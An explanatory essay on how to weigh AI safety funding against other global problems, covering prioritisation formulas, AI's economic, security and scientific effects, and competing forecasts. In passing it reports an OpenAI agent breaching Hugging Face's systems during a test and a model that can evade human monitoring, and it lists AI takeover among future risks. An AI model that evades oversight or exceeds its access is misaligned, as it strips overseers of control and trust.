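# Choosing how to prioritise AI safety effort relative to other global problems

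## The choice and the terms needed to make it

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing whole problems, such as malaria, climate change or the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), before choosing projects within any of them. Suppose a funder can divide $1 billion among AI safety, malaria prevention and biosecurity, which means preventing and preparing for dangerous outbreaks. Researchers have measured the effects of bed nets and antimalarial medicines many times. Biosecurity money buys protection, such as monitoring waste water for new pathogens, against a pandemic that may not come for decades. Part of an AI safety budget goes to research on systems that nobody has built yet.

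One such funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the AI developer OpenAI. In March 2026 it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Its chair, Taylor, set out a plan in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that covered disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). Observers expect tens of billions of dollars from AI fortunes to go to good causes, according to International Health Policies' *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026).

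Donors allocate money, which they can divide as finely as they like. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving says it is expanding its AI and biosecurity grants and, in the same year, its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. Someone choosing a career allocates working years, and can seldom spread them over more than one or two problems. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact more than a hundredfold. Research funders allocate grants, and so influence which questions scientists take up. Ministries have budgets, legal powers, officials' time and a limited supply of political attention.

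### What counts as AI safety effort

AI safety effort means money, work and policy attention aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It has four main kinds.

- **Technical research** looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them under control when they do not. A grants listing, My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, gives the aim as systems that are "trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned", where "aligned" means having goals that match human intentions.
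- **Evaluation** tests what a model can do and how it behaves, before and after release. Outside testers matter here, because a developer has reasons to want a good result.
- **Security** keeps thieves from copying a model and keeps the model inside the environment its developer has set for it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).
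- **Governance** covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that determine who may build and release powerful systems, and on what conditions.

Funders also pay for supporting work such as forecasting and training. EA Funds, a grantmaking body, has a new Transformative AI Fund that supports both, along with technical safety and governance. Supporting work counts towards the total as long as it serves the same aim.

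Plenty of spending on AI falls outside the definition of AI safety effort. The Gates Foundation has pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI through local-language models, health, education and advice for small farmers. This may be an excellent use of money, but Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* that the foundation concentrates more on spreading the technology's benefits than on safeguards.

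The border with biosecurity is harder to draw. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity lab, to which the two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access. The OpenAI Foundation classifies biosecurity under AI resilience. Coefficient Giving says it is seeking biosecurity proposals partly because AI could make it easier for bad actors to pursue new biological weapons. A workable rule is to classify spending by the stage at which it intervenes. Under this rule, preventing an AI model from helping someone design a pathogen counts as AI safety effort, while detecting or treating an outbreak, whatever its origin, counts as biosecurity. Without such a rule, a funder can count the same money twice and overstate what both fields receive.

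Three more terms describe what is at stake. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) considers it plausible that such a change could take decades or less, where earlier ones took centuries. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as through a lasting loss of control to AI systems. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered. Ordinary illness and death are usually measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A child who dies sixty years early accounts for about sixty DALYs, and an illness that takes away a fifth of someone's health for ten years accounts for two. Some sources use quality-adjusted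 life years (QALYs), which measure healthy life gained instead of lost.

### Expected value, marginal value and diminishing returns

The expected value of a project is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year. A vaccine project with a one-in-ten chance of ending it has an expected value of 5,000 deaths averted a year, the same as a delivery programme certain to avert 5,000. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores the two alike, but notes that a risk-averse person may value them differently. Much AI safety and biosecurity work resembles the vaccine project, so a funder who rejects expected value will find little use for the comparison that follows.

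Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or the next person, as opposed to the average. The two differ because people tend to take the best opportunities first. In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared this to a gold rush in which the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and the last need heavy machinery. Mass vaccination was among the best buys in global health until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it. Vaccines still do as much good as before, but a new donor has to look for the next-best opportunity.

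This is why a problem can deserve a great deal of the world's money and still be a poor place to spend the next dollar. Cotton-Barratt calls how much a problem should receive in total its absolute priority, and how much good additional spending would do its marginal priority, and gives climate change as a case where the two may differ. A parliament setting a national budget needs to know the absolute priority, while a single donor, who takes everyone else's spending as given, needs to know the marginal priority.

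In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that returns diminish in a field made up of many different problems, with benefits tending to grow with the logarithm of the resources. Each doubling of resources then adds about the same benefit, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, at a hundredth of the cost. New drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, since they have continued at a roughly steady rate while research spending grew exponentially, though there may be other causes too. The rule is approximate, and it probably understates returns in a field's earliest days and overstates them near its end.

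### The formula

For malaria a funder can often skip the theory. Trials and charity accounts permit a direct estimate, and 80,000 Hours, citing the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives $3,000 as enough to save a child's life. At that price $1 billion would save about 333,000 children, although the price would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. Nobody has a comparable record for preventing an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic. In such cases the usual method breaks marginal value into three factors that are easier to judge one at a time: scale, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name of Open Philanthropy, created the informal version, and 80,000 Hours later worked out a quantitative one with researchers at Oxford:

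> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives good done per extra dollar. "% of problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of the scale term and the numerator of the tractability term. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness.

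Each year, an imaginary district loses 50,000 DALYs to unsafe water and spends $2 million on the problem. Local engineers estimate that spending 1% more would remove another 0.2% of the harm.

| Factor | Question | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much good comes from solving 1% of the problem? | 500 DALYs averted |
| Tractability | What share does a 1% increase in resources solve? | 0.2% |
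| Neglectedness | By what percentage does one dollar increase resources? | 0.00005% |

Multiplying 500 by 0.2 and by 0.00005 gives 0.005 DALYs averted per dollar, or $200 per DALY. If the district already spent $20 million, and the other two factors stayed the same, each extra dollar would raise spending by a tenth as large a percentage, and the cost would be $2,000 per DALY.

The formula holds only for small additions, and $1 billion would be a large addition to a small field. Suppose a donor offers the water district an extra $20 million, ten times its current budget. If the first calculation is extended in a straight line, this 1,000% increase would solve 200% of the problem, which is impossible. With logarithmic returns, the same gift would solve about 48% of the problem, at an average of roughly $830 per DALY. A funder with a large sum therefore has to estimate the whole curve, or at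 least how many times the money would double the field's funding.

How a problem is defined can also distort the result. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, so "malaria" beats "global health" partly because someone has already picked out a promising piece. The method breaks down in the extreme case of a single village that no charity has reached. Current resources there are zero, so any dollar is an infinite percentage increase, even if helping its people costs as much as helping anyone else. Fixing each problem's boundaries beforehand, and using the same ones for all three factors, avoids this.

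Critics of the method object that anyone who knows all three factors already knows the marginal value and could have estimated it directly. They are right where a direct estimate exists, as it does for malaria. Elsewhere, it is easier to estimate what doubling a field's budget would achieve than what $1,000 would, and separating the factors shows where two people disagree. The resulting scores are rough. They sometimes make one problem look 10,000 times better to work on than another, but 80,000 Hours does not believe gaps that large. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the scores differ by a factor of about a hundred.

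### The state of AI and the order of the decision

For AI, all three factors depend on a technology that changes from month to month. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) notes that AI systems now contribute new knowledge in mathematics, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In biology, they find hidden structure in large and incomplete datasets, though many medical advances still require new measurements. They also write software. Early in 2026, according to Qureshi, a Google engineer reported that Anthropic's coding agent had taken an hour to prototype a system whose design her team had explored for a year. Leading developers say that their safety methods are imperfect. OpenAI's Astra model can sometimes evade human monitoring, according to The Straits Times. Taylor lists stronger industry standards and basic research on detecting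 safety problems among the work that still needs funding. Pollard reported that by September executives at leading AI companies were urging the industry to slow down.

A funder, a jobseeker and a ministry can all work through the decision in the same order:

1. Establish what advanced AI affects, and by what route.
2. Test the breadth argument, which holds that AI safety deserves priority because AI affects many domains at once. Wide effects may make a problem larger without making the next dollar any more useful.
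3. Estimate the expected harm from AI and from the other problems. This supplies the scale term.
4. Estimate what extra money and people would achieve in each field, which supplies tractability and neglectedness.
5. Decide how much future generations and very small probabilities should count. This step comes after the estimates so that the decision-maker can see which moral assumptions actually change the ranking.
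6. Reassess the other problems in the light of AI, since the technology could speed up a malaria vaccine or make an engineered pandemic more likely.
7. Divide the money, the working years or the public budget, allowing for what others are already doing and for returns that fall as each field grows.

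## How advanced AI affects many parts of society at once

Accounts of how advanced AI affects society often mix observations, such as the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026, with forecasts, such as a coup carried out by automated soldiers, which depends on machines that nobody has built. A funder can use both but has to attach a probability to the forecasts.

### How the effects spread

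Most machines take over one kind of work. Bank tellers kept their jobs after cash machines arrived, Qureshi points out, because they could move to tasks the machines could not do. A system that could also run the bank's computers, help set its strategy and advise its customers would leave tellers few tasks to move to. The same system could do equivalent work in a laboratory, a newspaper or a ministry. Economists call a technology with this reach a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), gives three marks of one: it spreads widely, it leads to further inventions, and its core technology keeps improving. AI appears to have all three.

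Advanced AI can spread quickly because it can be copied. A new engineer takes decades to raise and educate, but a developer with one trained model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Qureshi's estimates of how many copies could run of a model able to replace a human engineer range from thousands to hundreds of millions, so the figure is very uncertain. Copying also spreads faults, so a bank and a hospital that use the same model share its weaknesses. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the developer cannot take them back.

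Competition makes it harder for AI developers to prioritise safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes developers as stuck in a collective action problem, where even those who fear a catastrophe gain little by stopping alone. It estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, so they have a reason to stress how little one country can do. But the incentive they describe would exist even if they were wrong about the danger.

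The last mechanism is that when AI does work people used to do, income and bargaining power pass to whoever controls the models and chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to companies, armies and whole countries in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

### The economy

So far the largest measurable effect is a building boom. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, gives a projection of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. They are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and private credit, which exposes outside lenders and investors to losses if demand for AI falls short. Van Nieuwerburgh also estimates that the planned American build-out would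 cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. This estimate assumes that builders can find the power, sites and money.

The AI boom has raised American output surprisingly little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, ran the Federal Reserve's large economic model with and without the data centres. He found that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about $90 billion in an economy of roughly $30 trillion, because the United States imports most of what goes into it. Using the companies' capital spending to measure AI's contribution to output would therefore give a figure several times too high. With the accompanying stock market boom included, the gain was about 0.6%, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman warns that this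 is one model, and the calculation leaves out any gain in productivity.

A transformation of the economy would have to show up in productivity, or output per hour of work. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". In July Furman gave the Chinese business outlet Yicai a rough estimate, reported in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total, and AI may have contributed half a percentage point of that. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that he could find no AI miracle in the figures for 2024 and 2025. Carollo and colleagues also judge the effect on productivity small so far, and think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. They find small and mixed effects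 on jobs.

AI may still raise productivity despite these figures. Most firms use it little or not at all. Furman says others have hired people to work out how to use it, which adds hours before it adds output and so lowers measured productivity for a while. Perhaps 10% of firms have worked it out and gained a great deal. Furman's central forecast is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, well below the 10% some in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, output per hour would be about 10% higher with 2.5% annual growth than with 1.5%. With 10% annual growth, it would be 2.6 times its starting level.

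### Rivalry between states

Advanced AI needs specialised chips, which governments can control. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centre operators that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to have licences for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in such centres abroad without importing them. One of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

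China has proposed its own controls on AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft covering 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

The two governments also disagree about distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. It is unclear how much distillation matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*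 (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

All this is much stronger evidence that governments expect AI to shift power between them than that it has already done so. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that reaching a milestone a few months early would bring lasting dominance. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind, and argued that the country that gains most will be the one that uses AI across its industries. They thought China lagged well behind the United States in doing this, for example in cloud computing and workforce training.

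A funder who adds up effects domain by domain can also easily count a chip rule several times, since it belongs to trade, technology and national security. The funder should count it only once, because it is a single event.

### Cybersecurity

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

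So the observed effect is that familiar crimes have become easier to commit. The report does not establish that AI can defeat a well-defended organisation, and some of the increase in AI-assisted attacks may be attacks that the same people would otherwise have carried out without AI.

Cybersecurity is the domain where harm can follow most quickly from a new capability. A company that wants to profit from AI has to build products, train staff and change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI's economic effects to be slow, accept that an attacker can skip these steps. They think the outcome depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and they are fairly hopeful about this. For years, programs called fuzzers have searched for software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs, at a scale no human can match. Anyone can use them for free, yet they have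 become a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still do not expect a smooth AI transition, and they see real risk for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

### Science and biology

Mathematics has changed the most. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these research problems, with little human effort per attempt.

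In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that AI would speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. A mathematical proof, for example, needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected a smaller speedup in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

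AI can speed up some parts of biology much more than others. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which might have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. But a drug also has to pass trials in people, and researchers cannot hurry a patient's response to treatment. If it takes four years to find a promising compound and eight more for trials and approval, AI that made the search ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4, a saving of 30%. To save much more time, AI would have to make trials shorter or fewer, for instance by picking compounds that fail less often.

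The limit applies to biological weapons too, though probably less strongly. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that faster progress will make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise an attacker needs, and they describe pathogens that could be engineered to spread faster and resist treatment. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that information is not enough. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text, and governments can intervene at each of these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. However, an attacker does not need to satisfy a regulator or show that the product is safe, so some of the delays that slow medicines would not slow an attack. The mathematical results are evidence of strong reasoning, but they do not show that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work.

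### Political power

Nearly all the claims in this domain are forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can desert, and a ruler who loses enough of them falls. An army and a civil service of AI systems that obey the ruler would remove this check. Automated forces could also make coups easier, because an insider could hide instructions in the software that controls them. Once in power, a regime could use AI for surveillance and keep its AI supporters loyal for far longer than human ones.

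If AI and robots do most of the work, wages make up a smaller share of income, and more goes to the owners of capital and land. Ownership is already much more unequal than income. People who have no wealth and whose labour nobody needs would find it hard to regain influence.

These outcomes become far more likely if one group gets ahead and stays there, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so its methods spread within months. They also distinguish what a system can do, which they call capability, from what people allow it to do, which they call power. For example, a government can decline to give a capable system control of weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a short lead could become decisive. If the growth rate itself rises, the gap between two countries on the same path a few months apart will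 widen in relative terms.

The closest evidence from 2026 concerns who controls the models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Both sides clearly thought control of the model was worth fighting over, but the case does not show that AI has concentrated power in anyone's hands. AI manipulation of elections, a widely predicted harm, had also not materialised by September 2025, according to the AI as Normal Technology newsletter.

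### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines these forecasts into one argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many challenges to arrive close together, because AI will speed up the research that produces them. They reject the idea that everything depends on whether developers can align AI.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the effort available from AI grows much faster. Each year, the computing power for running models rises about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, a growth rate of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate. This makes little difference to total research effort while AI's contribution is small. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to be able to do as much research as all human researchers within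 two decades, and possibly much sooner. The total would then begin to grow at something like AI's rate.

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce the progress that would take a century at the recent pace. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the growth in the scenario is still about a thousand times greater. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than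 not.

People and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting problems "grand challenges", and include opportunities that people might waste.

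| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems disempower the people trying to control them |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals |
| Concentration of power | A small group seizes a state with automated forces |
| Value lock-in | A regime uses loyal AI to preserve its ideas indefinitely |
| AI agents and digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of systems without knowing whether they are conscious |
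| Space governance | The first country or company to reach resources in space takes them |
| Competitive pressures | Countries that neglect safety outgrow careful ones |
| Epistemic disruption | Cheap, skilled persuasion spreads false beliefs |
| Abundance | Great wealth arrives but stays in a few hands |
| Unknown unknowns | Inventions and ideas that nobody has yet imagined |

The calculation is less secure than its large margins suggest. Halving a growth rate would barely affect the result, but the result would change a great deal if extra thinking could not replace experiments, factories or permission to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that it often can, because AI could reuse old data, run simulations and design much better experiments. This is a judgement about how research works, and it cannot be checked against the growth figures.

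### Slow diffusion through institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) disagree on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because people and organisations have to adopt it first.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to effect into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software in slides for the World Bank. Researchers develop language models. A company turns them into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users build simple apps with it. Eventually people change how they do things, in this case by using highly personalised software. A better model speeds up the first stage but does little for the last, which may require new laws, new habits or reorganising whole firms. American air traffic control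 still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious.

In medical research, for example, an AI system might design excellent studies, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society will not and should not let it run large experiments on people by itself. It therefore could not fully take over a medical researcher's job, however capable it became. They likewise doubt that self-improving AI systems would lead to superintelligence, because they think the obstacles lie mostly outside the system.

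They argue for their views on safety separately from their economics, and they say a reader can accept the economics and reject the views on safety. They think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, through oversight and limits on what systems may do. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to insist on both. For deliberate misuse, they recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

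### How the evidence of 2026 bears on the two views

The productivity figures fit slow diffusion well. Capable models have been on sale for years, but most firms barely use them and the gains are hard to find. This is evidence against predictions of an immediate boom, but weaker evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. They expect acceleration only once AI matches the whole human research effort, so their forecast also allows for ordinary growth until then.

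The results in mathematics support MacAskill and Moorhouse, who had named it as one of the fields that would speed up most. In September 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter described visions of AI automating science as out of reach, and in mathematics that is no longer true. Their diffusion argument still stands, because it never depended on models being weak. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption and its effects can test the economic half of their thesis.

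The investment boom is more ambiguous. It supplies the computing power on which the growth calculation depends, and if Van Nieuwerburgh's projection holds, a common objection to rapid progress becomes weaker. But debt, construction delays and chips that soon go out of date could cut the boom short.

The narrow gap between American and Chinese models supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because it makes a permanent lead for one country look harder to achieve. It also strengthens the case that rivalry will pressure developers to compromise on safety, since a developer only a few months ahead has little time for caution.

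MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall technological progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing can make up for a lack of progress in medicine, while Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the weakest sector limits long-run economic growth. Both could be right, since the first claim is about what people know how to do and the second is about what the economy produces. In that case, the world could gain decades' worth of new software, and perhaps new weapons, while GDP grew at 2% or 3% a year. Slow economic growth would then be poor evidence that the dangers were also arriving slowly.

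Some developments would help show which of the two views is right. The diffusion argument would look weak if the share of firms with large gains climbed from 10% to 50% within a few years, or if fields that depend on experiments began to advance as mathematics has. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade would look much less likely if AI kept solving research problems through the early 2030s while trials, construction and productivity growth continued at their old pace.

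## Whether wide effects are a reason to put AI safety first

AI will affect the economy, war, science and politics, whether it transforms society within ten years or over several decades. The breadth argument is that AI safety should therefore come before work on any one of these domains. In the simplest version, AI will affect everything, including whatever people in global health, animal welfare and nuclear security are trying to protect, so AI safety includes all the other causes. A donor who cares about malaria and one who cares about nuclear war would then both do best to fund AI safety.

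Some of the strongest cases for prioritising AI safety do not depend on AI having wide effects. *Longtermists should work on AI* addresses people who regard effects on the far future as a main consideration in deciding what to do now. It argues that no other cause has such large upsides and downsides, and that AI work would beat the second-best cause by a wide margin even after diminishing returns. It therefore rejects spreading resources over several causes. All of this could be true even if AI threatened humanity in only one way. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at a wide variety of tasks: the risks are significant, and fairly little work is being done to reduce them. Neither reason depends on how many domains AI affects.

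### Three claims in one

People who say that AI affects everything may mean that its many harms add up to a large total. This is a sound claim about scale, but the number of harms is a poor guide to their size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse count a development as a grand challenge if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The percentage is a share of the difference in value between immediate extinction and a civilisation whose members all work together for the best outcome. A challenge worth 0.1% and one worth 10% would each count as one item on their list of ten.

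Others mean that one project can reduce several harms. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this case for improving decisions in general. When they wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best AI models, although the public could. Better access might help these officials deal with bioweapons, power grabs and problems that nobody has foreseen. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that leaders would recognise an emergency when it began. The strength of this argument from wide effects depends on how much of each harm a project removes.

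A third group means that AI changes what other work achieves. If AI soon speeds up drug discovery, a laboratory that searches for compounds by hand today brings its discoveries forward by only a few years. If AI gives attackers biological knowledge they used to lack, controls on the materials they still have to buy become more valuable. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argues that treating "AI" as a cause area can confuse people, and that it is better to think of it as a set of predictions with consequences for most causes. A malaria charity that accepts the predictions should review its plans, but may find that nets are still an excellent purchase.

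### A sum over domains

A funder can put the argument into a formula:

> value per dollar = (L₁ × f₁ + L₂ × f₂ + … + Lₙ × fₙ) ÷ cost

L is the loss the funder expects in a domain if the project doesn't go ahead, and f is the fraction of that loss the project removes. If the project does nothing in a domain, f is zero there, however much damage AI may do.

Suppose ten domains each face an expected loss of $10 billion from AI. A general project removes 1% of the loss in two domains, which comes to $0.2 billion. A specialised project at the same cost removes 4% of the loss in one domain, which comes to $0.4 billion. The specialised project prevents twice as much loss even though it affects fewer domains. The general project would have to remove 1% of the loss in four domains to match it.

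Now suppose researchers discover that AI threatens two more domains, with $10 billion at stake in each. The total rises to $120 billion, but neither project averts any more losses than before. The formula based on scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the same answer if a funder applies it consistently. Scale rises by a fifth, but the share of the whole problem that the specialised project solves falls from 0.4% to 0.33%, so the product is still $0.4 billion. The usual mistake is to increase the scale without reducing the share.

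A project can also have wide effects that all depend on one uncertain step. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of causal paths from an action to its goal from the number of steps along each path. Promoting peace involves many paths and many steps. Handing out bed nets involves one path with a few steps: someone delivers the net, a family hangs it up, and mosquitoes stop biting. The discussion in *What is a broad intervention and what is a narrow* adds the mixed case of lobbying on education, which can have effects through many paths, but only after the law changes.

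The same reasoning applies to a campaign for an AI safety law. Suppose the campaign costs as much as each of the projects above, and the law would remove 2% of the loss across all ten domains, or $2 billion. If the law has a one-in-five chance of passing, the campaign is worth $0.4 billion, the same as the specialised project. If the chance is one in twenty, the campaign is worth $0.1 billion, half as much as the general project.

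Some of the fractions may be negative. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) considers a delay in building superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best human minds). McAleese guessed that an extra year of safety research would lower the existential risk from AI by about one percentage point. The delay would also leave humanity for another year without a system that could protect it from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which would add about 0.0001 percentage points of risk. On these figures, natural hazards are no reason to hurry. Dangers that people create, such as engineered pathogens, could matter more, and a funder who lists only the domains where a project helps will overlook the added risk from them.

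### Counting a harm twice

The sum is correct only if it counts each loss once. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths from different risk factors* gives an example from health statistics, in which two risk factors' shares of deaths add up to 120%, although removing both would prevent only 80% of deaths. The extra 40 points come from deaths that removing either factor alone would have prevented, which are counted under both.

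AI harms overlap in the same way. Suppose the expected loss from pandemics is $10 billion, and $3 billion of this comes from attackers who would need help from an AI model. It is reasonable to list $10 billion under biosecurity and $3 billion under AI, since safeguards on AI models could prevent the $3 billion loss and so could early detection of outbreaks. But adding the two entries counts the $3 billion twice, giving a total of $13 billion when the expected loss is $10 billion.

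Overlap also makes the value of one project depend on the others. Our World in Data describes researchers taking risk factors in order, such as estimating the share of deaths due to obesity after accounting for smoking. A funder can do the same with pandemics. Safeguards that halve the AI-assisted loss avert $1.5 billion and leave $8.5 billion. Outbreak detection that removes 20% of the remaining loss then averts $1.7 billion, compared with $2 billion on its own. The total averted is $3.2 billion in either order, but if the funder counts detection first, detection gets credit for $2 billion and the safeguards for only $1.2 billion. A charity can therefore make its project look better by counting it first.

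This problem is worse for the breadth argument than for most others, because a longer list of domains has more room for overlap.

### Other causes with wide effects

Wide effects alone don't justify putting AI safety first, because several other problems have them too. Climate change affects harvests, disease, migration and trade. Tension between great powers is a closer comparison to AI, because it can make many other dangers worse. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* treats international tension as an example.

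Tension between great powers can do harm without leading to war. During the Cold War the number of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing a treaty against them. 80,000 Hours identifies five routes from great power conflict to catastrophe: conventional war, nuclear war, bioweapons, AI and future technologies. Easing tension could reduce all five risks, only one of which is AI, so someone who prioritised problems by how widely their effects spread could conclude that diplomacy should come before AI safety.

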